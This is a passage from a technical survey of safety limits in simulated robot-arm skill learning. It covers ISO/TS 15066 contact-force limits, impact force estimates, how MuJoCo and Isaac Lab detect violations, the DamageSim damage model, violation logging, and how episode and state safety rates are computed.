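Neither simulated scene contains a person, so the 100 N limit protects the robot and the things around it. Robots that share a workspace with people have their own limits, which come mainly from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2016. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot applications, absorbs the specification and keeps its contact limits unchanged in an annex. The annex is guidance, but the binding text refers to it and requires integrators, the firms that install the robots, to measure contact forces and pressures. The European Union listed the 2025 edition as a harmonized standard on 7 September 2026, according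 to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, so a machine that follows it is presumed to meet the legal safety requirements the standard covers.

The limits differ by body region and by type of contact. In *quasi-static* contact, the robot clamps a body part that cannot move away. In *transient* contact, it strikes a body part that can recoil. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guidance sheet from Germany's statutory accident insurers, contains the values that ISO/TS 15066 adopted. These are some of its force limits:

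| Body region | Clamping | Free impact |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | No higher limit |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | No higher limit |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 N | 320 N |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 440 N |

The AMBIDEX limit of 100 N is below the clamping limit for every body region except the face, and DGUV says the workplace should be laid out to keep the head out of the robot's path. Judged on force alone, a skill that stays within the AMBIDEX limit therefore looks acceptable for work beside people, and even somewhat cautious.

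Its speed limit is much less cautious. Zanella and colleagues model a collision as two masses with a spring between them, where the spring stands for the person's soft tissue. The tissue is under the greatest load at the moment of maximum compression, when the two masses move at the same speed. Equating the kinetic energy lost by then with the energy stored in the spring gives

$$\frac12\,\frac{m_R m_H}{m_R+m_H}\,v^2=\frac{F^2}{2k}\qquad\text{so}\qquad F=v\sqrt{k\,\frac{m_R m_H}{m_R+m_H}}$$

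Here v is the speed of impact, F is the peak force, k is the stiffness of the tissue, and m_R and m_H are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. For a forearm, ISO/TS 15066 uses an effective mass of 2 kg, and DGUV gives a spring stiffness of 40 N/mm for measurements. If the robot's effective mass is 3 kg, the peak force is about 219 N for each metre per second of speed:

| Hand speed | Peak force on a forearm |
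|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 55 N |
| 0.46 m/s | 100 N |
| 1.46 m/s | 320 N, the limit for free impact |
| 2 m/s | 438 N |

A hand moving at AMBIDEX's permitted 2 m/s would hit a forearm with well over the allowed force, and with more than four times the robot's own force limit. That force would never appear in training because the simulation has no forearm to hit, so a skill can swing a hand through empty space at just under 2 m/s and count as safe. According to IBF Solutions, every application under the 2025 standard must provide a reduced-speed function with a ceiling of 250 mm/s, which corresponds to the first row of the table. That ceiling does not apply to all operation, but it indicates that 2 m/s is fast at close quarters.

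The 3 kg figure is an assumption. AMBIDEX's low-inertia arms would reduce the force, while a stretched posture could increase it greatly. The limits are also uncertain. According to DGUV, its force values come from a review of 180 published sources and mark the onset of very slight injury. Its pressure values come from an experiment in which 100 people reported when pressure became painful. According to Zanella and colleagues, ISO/TS 15066 describes its own data as limited and open to revision.

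A robot must satisfy limits on both force and pressure, and a sharp edge can exceed the pressure limit at a force that seems harmless. A force of 100 N spread over 1 cm² gives a pressure of 100 N/cm², which is below the pain threshold everywhere on the body. If the corner of a box concentrates the same force on 0.5 cm², the pressure rises to 200 N/cm², above the limits for the abdomen (140 N/cm²) and the forearm (180 to 190 N/cm²). Neither arm study limits pressure, and a limit on total force is the same for a padded palm as for the edge of a tool.

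Simulated and measured forces are not interchangeable either. An integrator measures the force on a spring covered with damping material to imitate the body. The gripper manufacturer Robotiq explains that a gripper's maximum grip force cannot be used to check compliance, because damping reduces the force that reaches the body part. A simulated force between a rigid hand and a rigid box lacks that cushioning. The simulation also advances in steps of 10 ms, whereas DGUV recommends reading the force at least once every millisecond.

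Anyone using discovered skills near people would therefore have to add a human body to the simulation or derive a speed limit for each posture from the force limits. Zanella and colleagues derive such speed limits, and note that the 2025 ISO standard treats only a whole application as collaborative, not a robot on its own. The same arm may be acceptable with a foam gripper but not with a screwdriver. The standard would not apply to a robot in a home, because it covers only industrial use and excludes consumer products and service robots to which the public has access (ISO, 2025).

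## How a simulator detects a violation

A limit such as "no more than 100 N on the robot" affects training only after someone has written code to check it. The simulator advances the scene in *physics steps* of a few milliseconds. The policy chooses a new action only once per *control step*, which usually spans several physics steps. After each physics step, the simulator holds the angle and speed of every joint, the position and orientation of every object, and a list of the places where bodies touch. The code compares these numbers with the limits, and the safety indicator is 1 if any limit is broken:

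$$I(s)=\max\big(I_{\text{joint}},\,I_{\text{speed}},\,I_{\text{workspace}},\,I_{\text{self-collision}},\,I_{\text{force}}\big)$$

Each term on the right is 0 or 1. The code can use values that the policy never receives, such as the contact forces in the cube scene, which the simulator already computes to keep solid bodies apart.

The examples here come mainly from MuJoCo and Isaac Lab, which both have detailed documentation. MuJoCo is an open-source physics engine from Google DeepMind, and Isaac Lab is NVIDIA's successor to Isaac Gym, the simulator used in both arm studies.

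### Joint readings and object positions

Joint limits are the easiest to check. MuJoCo's *XML Reference* lists one sensor for a joint's angle and another for its speed, and both copy numbers that the engine already has. A third sensor reads zero until the joint passes its physical limit, then turns negative. It can't check a limit with a safety margin, such as the 95% rule of Kim and colleagues, so the code has to compare the joint's angle with that limit directly.

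"95% of the limit" can mean two things if a joint doesn't turn equally far both ways. For an elbow that turns from −10° to 150°, scaling each limit by 0.95 allows −9.5° to 142.5°, while keeping the middle 95% of the range allows −6° to 146°. Scaling the limits leaves a margin of only half a degree at the lower end, which a joint turning at 10 rad/s crosses in less than a millisecond.

The code measures the hand's speed as the velocity of one point on it. If that point is at the wrist, the speed check can miss a fast swipe of the fingers, because the wrist may stay still while the fingertips swing around it.

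The check for whether an object has left the workspace also uses a single point. MuJoCo has a sensor that returns 1 while an object's position is inside a chosen volume and 0 otherwise, so the workspace term of the indicator is 1 minus this reading. If the position is the object's centre of mass and the volume ends at the table's edge, the reading changes at about the moment a cube would tip over the edge.

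The shape of the volume matters more, because an arm's reach is roughly round and a rectangular workspace fits it badly. A square 1.2 m wide and centred on the shoulder has corners 0.85 m from the shoulder. If the arm reaches only 0.8 m, it can't reach a box that comes to rest in a corner, but the simulator still counts the box as safe.

### Contacts between the robot's own links

To detect a self-collision, the simulator must first find which shapes touch. A model with 40 shapes has 780 possible pairs, and checking every one in detail would be slow. MuJoCo's *Computation* describes how the engine finds bodies whose bounding boxes overlap, excludes several kinds of pair by rule, and checks the exact geometry of only the remaining pairs.

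One rule drops pairs in which one link is mounted directly on the other. Many robot models let neighbouring links overlap at their shared joint, so without the rule they would be in permanent contact. With the rule, a forearm that folds back into its own upper arm produces no contact, and only a joint limit can catch it. Genesis' *Rigid Collision Detection* describes the same treatment of adjacent links in a third simulator.

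MuJoCo still checks links that are two joints apart. If two such links overlap in ordinary postures, the modeller can exclude the pair by name. The links can then pass through each other, and the indicator cannot detect a collision between them.

The code separates self-collisions from the remaining contacts by specifying which parts are touching. MuJoCo's contact sensor lets the designer define each side of a contact as a link and everything mounted on it, directly or indirectly. If the designer enters the robot's base on both sides, the sensor matches only contacts between one part of the robot and another. An example in mujocolab, a robot-learning toolkit built on MuJoCo, uses the robot's pelvis as the starting link and records only whether such a contact exists. To detect only collisions between a robot's two arms, the designer can enter the left arm on one side and the right arm on the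 other.

A gripper can cause false positives in this check. Its two fingers are usually both mounted on the hand, so the exemption for neighbouring parts does not cover contact between them, and closing an empty gripper counts as a self-collision. Excluding the pair from collision detection would let the fingers pass through each other, so it is safer to keep the contact in the physics and make the indicator ignore it.

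MuJoCo also replaces each detailed mesh with its convex hull, the shape a tight rubber sheet would take around it. This fills in the hollow of a C-shaped link, so the simulator reports a collision when a finger reaches into that space. The modeller can avoid this by building the link from several convex pieces.

A simulator can miss very fast collisions. By default, MuJoCo checks for overlaps only once per physics step, so thin or fast bodies can pass through each other between checks. In the earlier example of a box slipping from AMBIDEX's grip, the two hands closed at 2.7 m/s each. With 10 ms steps, the gap between them shrinks by 5.4 cm per step. Two flat hands with a combined thickness of less than 5.4 cm could therefore swap sides without overlapping at any check. An optional setting sweeps each shape along its path and catches such cases, although it can trigger the contact sensor one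 step early.

A distance sensor measures the gap between two bodies, even for pairs that the collision rules exclude, so the designer could also mark any gap under 2 cm between the arms as unsafe. This helps with slow movements, but at the speeds in the example, the hands cross the last 2 cm in less than half a step.

### What a force reading contains

MuJoCo's contact sensor can return the force, torque, position, direction and penetration depth of each contact point. The designer chooses how many points to keep and can select the deepest, those with the largest forces, or one artificial contact with the same overall effect as all of them. An older touch sensor adds up the strengths of all the forces pressing on a chosen zone, regardless of direction.

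Isaac Lab starts from a coarser measurement, the *net force* on a body, which is the vector sum of the forces from everything touching it. Isaac Lab's user guide *Contact Sensor* calls this the total contact force, which is slightly misleading. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.sensors.contact_sensor.contact_sensor_data* specifies that the sum includes only normal forces, which act at right angles to the surface, and leaves out friction. This omission matters little on a slippery surface but considerably more on rubber. If a fingertip with a friction coefficient of 1 presses with 75 N while dragging sideways with 75 N, the full force is 106 N, which exceeds a 100 N limit, but Isaac Lab's basic reading is only 75 N. Isaac Lab can track friction forces separately, but doesn't by default.

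The sensor can also break down the force by the body that exerts it. The Isaac Lab guide demonstrates this on a four-legged robot with a block under its left front foot and its right front foot on the ground. The net force is about 110 N on the left foot and 101 N on the right. When the sensors report only the force from the block, the left foot's sensor still reads 110 N and the right foot's reads zero. A single sensor that covers both hind feet cannot give this breakdown. Measuring how hard each finger presses on an object therefore requires a separate sensor for each finger.

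Net force is a common default elsewhere too. Genesis' *Contact and force sensors* lists it as the output of its force sensor. The physics engine has to work out individual contacts before it can compute a net force, so the detail is lost only in the sensor's output. According to NVIDIA's *Contact sensor*, the simulation has full information about contact pairs, directions and points, while the sensor imitates a simple contact pad on a real robot. Net force is therefore a realistic input to a policy, but there is no reason to limit a violation indicator to it.

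### A crushed box with a net force of 5 N

Suppose a hand presses down with 120 N on a box that weighs 5 N and rests on a table. The table must hold up both the weight and the push, so it pushes back with 125 N. The two contact forces point in opposite directions, and their vector sum is

$$125-120=5\text{ N}$$

which is the net force on the same box when nobody touches it. If the limit is 100 N, the crushing goes unnoticed. Adding the magnitudes instead gives 120 + 125 = 245 N.

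Using the largest single contact force may not fix this, because engines represent contact between flat surfaces as a few points. MuJoCo can use up to four for a box on a plane. If the hand and the table each touch the box at four points and the load is spread evenly, the largest force at any point is about 31 N.

| Reading on the box | Value | Breaks a 100 N limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Net force | 5 N | No |
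| Largest force at one contact point | 31 N | No |
| Largest force from one partner | 125 N | Yes |
| Sum of all magnitudes | 245 N | Yes |

The sum of contact forces includes forces that support an object as well as forces that crush it, so a 200 N crate standing untouched on the floor would break the limit. The force from one partner has the same problem when that partner is the floor, but the designer can exclude the floor and count only the robot's hands. Either measure works for a box that weighs 5 N, because the force supporting it is small.

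If two hands squeeze a box with 120 N each, the AMBIDEX limit of 100 N on forces on the robot would catch the violation, because the box pushes on each hand with 120 N from one direction. The check would fail if the code added the forces over the whole robot, because the forces on the two hands are equal and opposite and would cancel. It would also miss a finger wedged between a box and a table, because the opposing forces on the finger cancel when added. The designer therefore has to decide which body to measure and which forces to add.

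### A 4 ms impact between readings

A hard impact may last only a few milliseconds. Suppose the force is above the limit for 4 ms, and the code reads the sensor once per control step, every 20 ms. If the impact is equally likely to begin at any moment, the chance that a reading falls within it is

$$\frac{4\text{ ms}}{20\text{ ms}}=0.2$$

so the indicator catches about one such impact in five. Three independent impacts in an episode would leave at least one mark only 49% of the time. The timing may not be random, either. A policy starts each new movement at a control step, so a particular skill might hit the box 8 ms after a reading every time, and the code would then never catch it.

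Joint angles can also change a lot between readings. A joint moving at 10 rad/s turns 11.5° in 20 ms, more than the 8.5° safety margin in the earlier example. It could cross the margin and strike the mechanical stop between two readings, and the indicator would mark the violation only after the impact.

The remedy is to check every limit after every physics step and keep the worst result until the next control step. If a control step contains K physics steps, the indicator for the whole interval is

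$$I=\max\big(I(s_1),\,I(s_2),\,\dots,\,I(s_K)\big)$$

Isaac Lab's sensor can store past readings for this purpose, but *Source code for isaaclab.sensors.contact_sensor.contact_sensor_cfg* sets the default number to zero, which keeps only the current reading. The user guide's example stores six readings with a physics step of 5 ms. These cover 30 ms, enough for a 20 ms control step. The sensor also reserves memory for a fixed number of contacts, shared by all parallel copies of the scene. According to the same source code, a scene with many contacts can exceed this limit, which makes the measurements inaccurate.

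Reading the contact force more often doesn't help when the physics step is longer than the impact, because the simulator spreads the impact over the whole step. For example, a real blow that transfers 0.8 N·s of momentum in 4 ms has an average force of 0.8/0.004 = 200 N. A simulator with 10 ms steps, the interval Kim and colleagues used, spreads the same blow over at least one step, so the average force is at most 0.8/0.01 = 80 N. With a 100 N limit, the real impact would be detected as a violation but the simulated one would not. MuJoCo may spread the blow further, because it treats a contact as a damped spring and, by default, keeps the spring's time constant at or above two physics steps.

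Zhang and colleagues recommend limits on a force's size, its rate of change, and its *impulse*, which is force added up over time. Impulse is the most useful of these for simulated impacts. In the example, it is 0.8 N·s at either step size, although the code must add up the force over the whole impact to calculate it. A limit on the size of the force works better for a hand that presses steadily on a box, since even a gentle press builds up a large impulse if it lasts long enough.

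### From forces to damage

A force of 100 N will shatter a wineglass but leave a table unharmed, so a single force limit cannot suit every object. A check against that limit also returns to "safe" as soon as the force stops, even if the glass is broken. *OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with DamageSim, an add-on for two household-robot simulators, one of which runs on MuJoCo. DamageSim gives the robot and every object a *health* value that starts at 100 and can fall to 0.

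DamageSim calculates the damage at each physics step, separately for each rigid part of an object. It first finds the direction in which the part is accelerating, â, and splits every contact force f_k into a component along that direction and a remainder across it. Then it adds the magnitudes:

$$F_\parallel=\sum_k\big|f_k\cdot\hat a\big|,\qquad F_\perp=\sum_k\big\|f_k-(f_k\cdot\hat a)\,\hat a\big\|$$

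The reason for the split is that an impact changes an object's motion, so its force lies along the acceleration. Forces that squeeze an object without moving it mostly contribute to F⊥. Because DamageSim adds magnitudes, opposing forces cannot cancel as they do in a net force. It then combines the two sums into a load, compares the load with a threshold E, and converts any excess into damage:

$$\varepsilon=\alpha F_\parallel+\beta F_\perp,\qquad \text{damage}=\Lambda\,\max(\varepsilon-E,\,0)$$

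The weights α and β determine how sensitive the part is to impacts and to steady pressure, and Λ is the health lost per newton of excess force. DamageSim subtracts the damage from the part's health at every step. An object's health is that of its least healthy part, so a mug with a broken handle counts as broken.

For a worked case, take a bowl that weighs 5 N, with these invented parameters: α = 1, β = 0.5, E = 40 N and Λ = 0.1. A hand shoves the bowl sideways with 60 N while pressing down with 30 N, and the table pushes up with 35 N. Ignoring friction, the bowl accelerates sideways. So F∥ is 60 N and F⊥ is 30 + 35 = 65 N, which gives

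$$\varepsilon=1\times60+0.5\times65=92.5\text{ N},\qquad \text{damage}=0.1\times(92.5-40)=5.25$$

If the shove lasts two physics steps, the bowl's health falls from 100 to 89.5. The force on the hand is about 67 N, so it would not exceed a 100 N limit on the robot.

If the same hand presses the bowl against the table with 120 N, the bowl does not move and the force magnitudes again add up to 245 N. If this sum is counted as F⊥, the load is 122.5 N and the damage is 8.25 per step, so the bowl's health reaches zero at the thirteenth step. DamageSim therefore detects crushing that would not show up in the net force.

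The case also shows two weaknesses in the formula. A bowl at rest has no direction of acceleration, so if tiny numerical errors make it vibrate up and down, all 245 N counts as F∥, and the damage more than doubles to 20.5 per step. The formula also omits the length of the time step, so a bowl under steady pressure breaks sooner in a simulation with shorter steps unless someone adjusts Λ. Thirteen steps last 65 ms at 5 ms each, but only 26 ms at 2 ms each.

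People set all these parameters by hand, and Balaji and colleagues name this as a limitation, along with the rough physics. They hope that language models can take over much of the work. Some of their own values show how much depends on judgement:

| Object | α | β | Threshold E | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wineglass | 1 | 0.5 | 15 N | 100 |
| Bottle of beer | 1 | 0.5 | 15 N | 100 |
| Bottle of wine | 1 | 0.5 | 50 N | 100 |
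| Box of crackers | 0.1 | 0.8 | 200 N | 1 |
| Robot | 0.01 | 1 | 70 N | 0.2 |

With Λ at 100, a load one newton above the threshold destroys a wineglass in a single step. The health scale is therefore barely more gradual than a yes-or-no indicator for fragile objects, although each object has its own threshold and stays broken once it breaks.

The robot's own values are less suited to detecting hard blows. When a hand punches a table with 500 N, the blow slows the hand along its own direction, so nearly all the force counts as F∥. This force is multiplied by 0.01, giving a load of about 5 N, far below the robot's threshold of 70 N. The robot would therefore lose no health, though the table might. By contrast, the robot loses 10 points per step under a steady force of 120 N perpendicular to the acceleration. Under the AMBIDEX force limit, the punch counts as a violation.

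DamageSim also has simpler formulas for heat and spilled liquid, which work only in the simulator that models temperature and fluids. The total damage can be multiplied by a weight w and subtracted from the reward as a penalty, or it can serve as the cost in a constrained Markov decision process, where the limit caps the amount of health lost.

### How DamageSim performed

Balaji and colleagues tested DamageSim on policies for specific household tasks, and none of the tests used skill discovery. They first measured how much damage existing policies cause. GR00T, a large NVIDIA model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, opened a microwave door in 92% of attempts, but did so without damage in only 4% of attempts. The paper reports 30 attempts per task, but the percentages are all multiples of 4, which fits 25 attempts better. With 25 attempts, GR00T would have opened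 the door 23 times, only once without damage.

Other tasks had similar gaps. GR00T turned on a stove in 88% of attempts and did so safely in 8%. It moved an object from a counter to a microwave in 20% of attempts, and every success was safe, yet the average health in the scene was only 29. The damage must have happened mostly in failed attempts, which a count of unsafe successes would leave out. All these figures depend on the hand-set thresholds, and raising them would make the same movements look safer.

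A reinforcement learning experiment is closer to the problem of skill discovery, because the policy started from scratch. A robot began each episode holding a plate above a counter and had to place it on a target. The task reward increased as the plate came closer to the target, and dropping the plate was the quickest way to bring it closer. With this reward alone, the robot learned to drop the plate, and almost no attempts were safe. After Balaji and colleagues added a damage penalty with a weight of 2, the robot put the plate down gently, and over 80% of attempts were successful and safe. The policy learned to avoid damaging forces even though it received only the positions of the hand and the plate, not force measurements.

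In two other experiments, the damage penalty improved policies that had already learned from human demonstrations. When the task was to move a cup of water, training could change the policy itself, and safe completion rose from 20% to 100%. When the task was to shelve a cereal box, the original policy stayed frozen, and a second policy chose only the random noise that the original turned into movements. Safe completion rose from 13% to 33%. This setup resembles a policy that chooses among frozen skills, so the result suggests that penalizing damage at that level helps but may leave many unsafe movements in place. The comparison between the two experiments is loose because their tasks and algorithms also differed.

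The hardware trial used a real Franka Panda, the arm from the cube scene, on two tasks: shelving a cereal box near fragile objects and pouring water near a laptop. Both policies learned in simulation from human demonstrations. For one of them, Balaji and colleagues removed every demonstration in which any object's health fell below 95. The other learned from demonstrations whose operators had not seen any health readings. Each policy made 20 attempts, ten per task:

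| | Damage-filtered demonstrations | Demonstrations without health readings |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 75% | 70% |
| Completed it safely | 65% | 5% |
| Behaved unsafely | 15% | 75% |

Unsafe behaviour fell from 15 attempts in 20 to 3 in 20, too large a difference to put down to chance, even with so few attempts. Filtering may not account for the whole drop, because the filtered set included demonstrations by people who had watched the health readings as they worked and may have moved more carefully as a result. Nobody can read an object's health on a real robot, so the researchers judged safety by eye, counting toppled objects and spilled water. The trial therefore supports using DamageSim to choose safer demonstrations, but it does not test whether the calculated loads match real forces.

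## How violations are logged and counted

A simulator that checks its limits at every step logs each step as safe (0) or unsafe (1), so a single accident can produce hundreds of unsafe readings. Joy (2026) points out in *Alpha* that half a second of contact produces more than 100 unsafe readings when the simulator checks 240 times a second. A count of readings would therefore make one long scrape look worse than fifty separate blows.

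### From readings to events

Joy's monitor, written for a simulated arm that follows a language model's plans, groups the readings into events. An event opens at the first unsafe step and closes after 15 consecutive steps (about 62 ms) without a violation. In one test condition, this rule reduced 124 unsafe readings to two events. Every closing window tested, from 1 to 60 steps, gave the same count because each violation lasted for hundreds of steps.

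Counts of short impacts depend more on the window. If a hand rattles against a box three times with 40 ms between contacts, a 15-step window counts one event and a 5-step window counts three. An event count therefore means little unless the paper also reports the window.

Some violations last until the episode ends. If a cube falls on the floor and stays there, the violation's logged duration depends on when the cube fell, not on how hard it landed. Counts can also be too low if a monitor stays in its "violated" state after one failure, because it can't register another. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), which checks temporal safety rules on simulated arms, gives each monitor a recovery condition. For example, when an arm recovers from an unstable grasp, the monitor resets and can count the next unstable grasp.

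### What to record

During training, Kim and colleagues store the skill vector, the state, the action, the next state and the safety indicator for every step. Their pictures of AMBIDEX also name the limits broken in each frame, so their software could tell the limits apart even though their published rates do not. Neither arm study publishes a log of individual violations. The entry below is a suggestion, not an established format:

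| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Current and previous skill vectors | Finding the skills that cause violations |
| Random seed and policy version | Replaying the episode |
| Step at which the event began | Putting events in order |
| Limit broken, and the bodies involved | Separating kinds of violation |
| Peak measured value | Judging severity, and recounting under a looser limit |
| Duration | Telling a knock from a steady press |
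| Saved state from before the event | Restarting shortly before the accident |

If the simulator is deterministic, a replay with the same seed and policy recreates the cube's starting pose and the policy's random choices. Joy's simulator was deterministic, since repeated runs with the same planner and fault setting misplaced the block by the same distance, to the millimetre. Runs may not be so repeatable in a simulator that handles thousands of scenes in parallel, which is a reason to save the state as well.

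The saved state must be early enough for someone to try out a correction. Suppose AMBIDEX releases a box at 2 m/s, the friction coefficient is 0.3, and the workspace ends 50 cm away. The box crosses the boundary 0.33 s later, 33 simulation steps after the hand last touched it. A state saved ten steps before the violation would be too late, because the box would already be sliding out of control. The saved state would have to come from before the shove.

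Skill switches cause a similar delay. Kim and colleagues change the skill vector z every 100 steps, so a box that leaves the workspace at step 105 was probably pushed by the skill that ended at step 100. If the log entry omits the previous skill vector, an analyst would blame the wrong skill.

The order of violations helps to identify their cause, but a pooled indicator would record only that something was unsafe. In the earlier example of a box slipping from AMBIDEX's grip, the hands may exceed the speed limit and then the force limit as they collide. A speed violation followed a few steps later by a force violation therefore suggests a lost grip, which the saved state can confirm.

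It is useful to log the measured value of each violation because the limit can change. Joy counts a contact as violent only above 3,000 N, thirty times the AMBIDEX limit, because ordinary grasps in that simulator produce spikes of 2,000 to 2,600 N. If a log includes peak forces, anyone can recount the recorded events under a higher limit without running the robot again. It is safer to log with a low limit and raise it afterwards, since events below the original limit are not recorded.

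A count of violations also doesn't measure their severity. *MDPO* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which trains simulated robot hands on specific tasks, tracks both the total cost of an episode and the highest cost at any single step. If the force exceeds its limit by 10 N for ten steps in one episode and by 100 N for one step in another, the excess adds up to 100 in both. A yes-or-no indicator counts ten unsafe states in the first episode and one in the second, so it ranks the milder episode as worse. Of these measures, only the largest single-step excess ranks the second episode as more severe.

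With enough entries, an analyst can use the skill vectors to find where in skill space the violations occur. *ROBOGATE* (2026) estimates a robot policy's probability of failure across its operating conditions and looks for the boundary where that probability reaches 50%. The same approach could be used for discovered skills, with z in place of the operating conditions. If z is a direction in a plane, a simple chart with 36 sectors of 10° is enough. In the Panda study, z has six dimensions, so its direction is specified by five angles. Dividing each angle into ten intervals would give 100,000 bins, nearly all of them empty. An analyst would instead have to fit a model of the violation probability or compare each failed skill with its nearest neighbours.

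### Two safety rates that cannot be compared

Emukpere and colleagues report a *state safety rate*, the share of visited states that break no limit. Kim and colleagues report an *episode safety rate*, the share of episodes in which no limit is broken at any step. For N episodes of T steps each, where s_{i,t} is the state at step t of episode i, the definitions are

$$R_{\text{state}}=1-\frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}I(s_{i,t}),\qquad R_{\text{episode}}=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{t}I(s_{i,t})$$

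The AMBIDEX paper mistakenly calls its safety rate "the ratio of unsafe episodes", though it also equates the rate with one minus the probability of failure. The rate must be the share of safe episodes, because it rises when the researchers tighten the safety limit.

The state rate, the share of states that are safe, doesn't determine how many episodes are safe. The lowest state rate that Emukpere and colleagues give for moving cubes along set paths is 99.97%. In 100 episodes of 300 steps, that means nine unsafe states out of 30,000. If all nine are in one episode, 99% of the episodes are safe, but if each is in a different episode, only 91% are.

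If f is the share of unsafe states and T is the number of steps per episode, the share of unsafe episodes can be anything from f to T × f, up to a maximum of 100%. With 300 steps, every episode can be unsafe even when 99.67% of states are safe, because one unsafe step is enough to make an episode unsafe. So although AMBIDEX's unconstrained skills produced almost no safe episodes, this doesn't establish that the robot spent most of its time in unsafe states.

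Kim and colleagues constrain the probability that a visited state is unsafe, but they report the share of episodes with no unsafe states. A 1% limit would allow an average of three unsafe states per 300-step episode. If those were spread evenly, every episode would contain a violation and the reported share would be zero.

The share of episodes without a violation also depends on episode length. If 99% of 300-step episodes are safe and the risk per step stays constant, about 98% of 600-step episodes will be safe, and about 90% of 3,000-step episodes. The share of states in violation would not change with episode length if violations were equally frequent and equally long throughout.

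The episode rate is more informative for limits where one breach can break something, such as contact force. The state rate suits harm that builds up with exposure, such as a motor running too hot. Huang and colleagues note that an episode rate counts one brief violation the same as a sustained or repeated one, so they also publish the number and duration of violations.

### Stopping at the first violation

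Many simulations end an episode as soon as something goes wrong, which saves computing time but changes the state rate. For example, the cube might fall at step 61 in one of ten 300-step episodes and stay on the floor. If the simulation continues, 240 of the 3,000 states are unsafe and the state rate is 92%. If it stops at the fall, only one of 2,761 states is unsafe and the state rate is 99.96%. The robot's behavior up to the fall is identical in both cases, and the episode rate is 90% either way.

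Ending an episode early also hides any violations that would have followed. If an episode ends when the arm drops the cube, the log omits the joint it would then have driven into its end stop, so violations that tend to come late look rarer than they are. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for arms controlled by large pretrained models, continues each run after a violation, which suits evaluation. There may be good reasons to stop early in training, but the resulting violation rates are not comparable with those from full-length episodes.

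### Skills that always fail

A 99% episode rate could come from 100 skills that each fail once in a hundred attempts, or from 99 safe skills and one that always fails. An engineer can bar a second policy from choosing the one bad skill, but if every skill fails occasionally, the skills need more training. One bad skill can also make more than 1% of episodes unsafe, because a second policy doesn't choose skills evenly. If the bad skill is the quickest way to move a box to its target, the second policy may use it in most episodes, and most of those episodes will be unsafe.

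Running each of 100 random skill vectors once cannot distinguish these cases. That requires repeating each skill from different starting positions and publishing the results by skill, for instance as the share of skills with any violation and the violation rate of the worst skill. Neither arm study does this.

The highest failure rate among many skills is partly due to chance, so the skill that produced it should be retested. If each of 100 skills truly fails 1% of the time and runs 30 times, a given skill has only a 3.6% chance of failing at least twice, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is about 97%. That skill would appear to fail about 7% of the time or more. Rerunning the suspicious skills with new seeds shows which are really dangerous.

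### No violations in n episodes

An evaluation without a single violation doesn't show that the risk is zero. If each episode has a probability p of containing a violation, the chance of seeing none in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, gives upper bounds of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. The bound is about 3% after 100 clean episodes and falls to 0.1% after about 3,000.

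The number of episodes needed to bound the failure rate depends on the chosen confidence level. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that about 45 episodes without a violation are enough to bound the rate at 5% with 90% confidence. With 95% confidence, it takes 59. A single violation raises the requirement. One violation in 100 episodes gives an upper bound of about 4.7% at 95% confidence.

A requirement of zero violations is easier to meet in a test with few episodes. *ROBOGATE* approves a policy only if it records no collisions, among other conditions. A policy that collides in 1% of episodes would meet that condition in 82% of 20-episode tests but only 5% of 300-episode tests. Small tests are hard to justify for simulated arms, since one batch of the 16,000 parallel scenes used for AMBIDEX, if it had no collisions, would bound the risk at about 0.02%.

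That calculation assumes independent episodes, each with its own random skills and starting position. Suppose someone tests ten skill vectors z 30 times each and sees no violation. If failure depends mainly on z, the test is closer to ten independent trials than to 300, and the bound for the whole repertoire is 26% instead of 1%. Successive states are even less independent, so 30,000 safe states from 100 episodes do not justify a bound of 3/30,000. The bound also applies only to the distribution tested, so a second policy that favours a few skills, or a heavier cube, requires a new test.

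### A motionless arm is safe

An arm that never moves gets a perfect safety rate under either definition, so Emukpere and colleagues also report *coverage*. They divide a region 50 cm on each side into 125 cells of 10 cm, run 100 episodes for each method with each of four training seeds, and count the cells that the cube visits.

Even this measure isn't zero for a motionless arm, because the cube begins each episode somewhere in a 24 cm square. If that square is at the centre of the region, it overlaps nine cells, so the arm would score about nine. That baseline is worth publishing with the results.

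The large pretrained models in Peng and colleagues' benchmark show how much inaction can flatter a safety rate, although they are not discovered skills. Before further training on the benchmark's tasks, three models were safe in 78% to 83% of runs. In the runs where they touched a relevant object at all, they broke a safety rule 30% to 54% of the time. The overall violation rate is the product of the two parts:

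$$P(\text{violation})=P(\text{contact})\times P(\text{violation}\mid\text{contact})$$

One model, π0.5, touched a relevant object in 41% of runs and broke a rule in 54% of those, giving an overall violation rate of 22%. After training on safe demonstrations, it touched a relevant object in 84% of runs and broke a rule in 21% of those, so the overall rate fell only slightly, to about 18%. For another model, SmolVLA, the overall violation rate more than doubled, from 17% to 37%, even though the rate among runs with contact fell.

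Huang and colleagues divide violations by opportunities, such as the number of grasps. If one skill drops the cube once in two grasps and another drops it twice in twenty, the second has more drops but drops the cube one-fifth as often per grasp. They also found that a policy can have a lower violation rate but be much worse at its task. When they gave a pretrained model a long list of safety instructions, the share of runs with a violation fell from 72% to 65%, while task success fell from 44% to 7%.

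A thrown cube can inflate coverage by passing through several cells on its way off the table. Counting only the cells that the cube reaches before any violation would prevent this.

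## Constraining discovery with a learned safety critic

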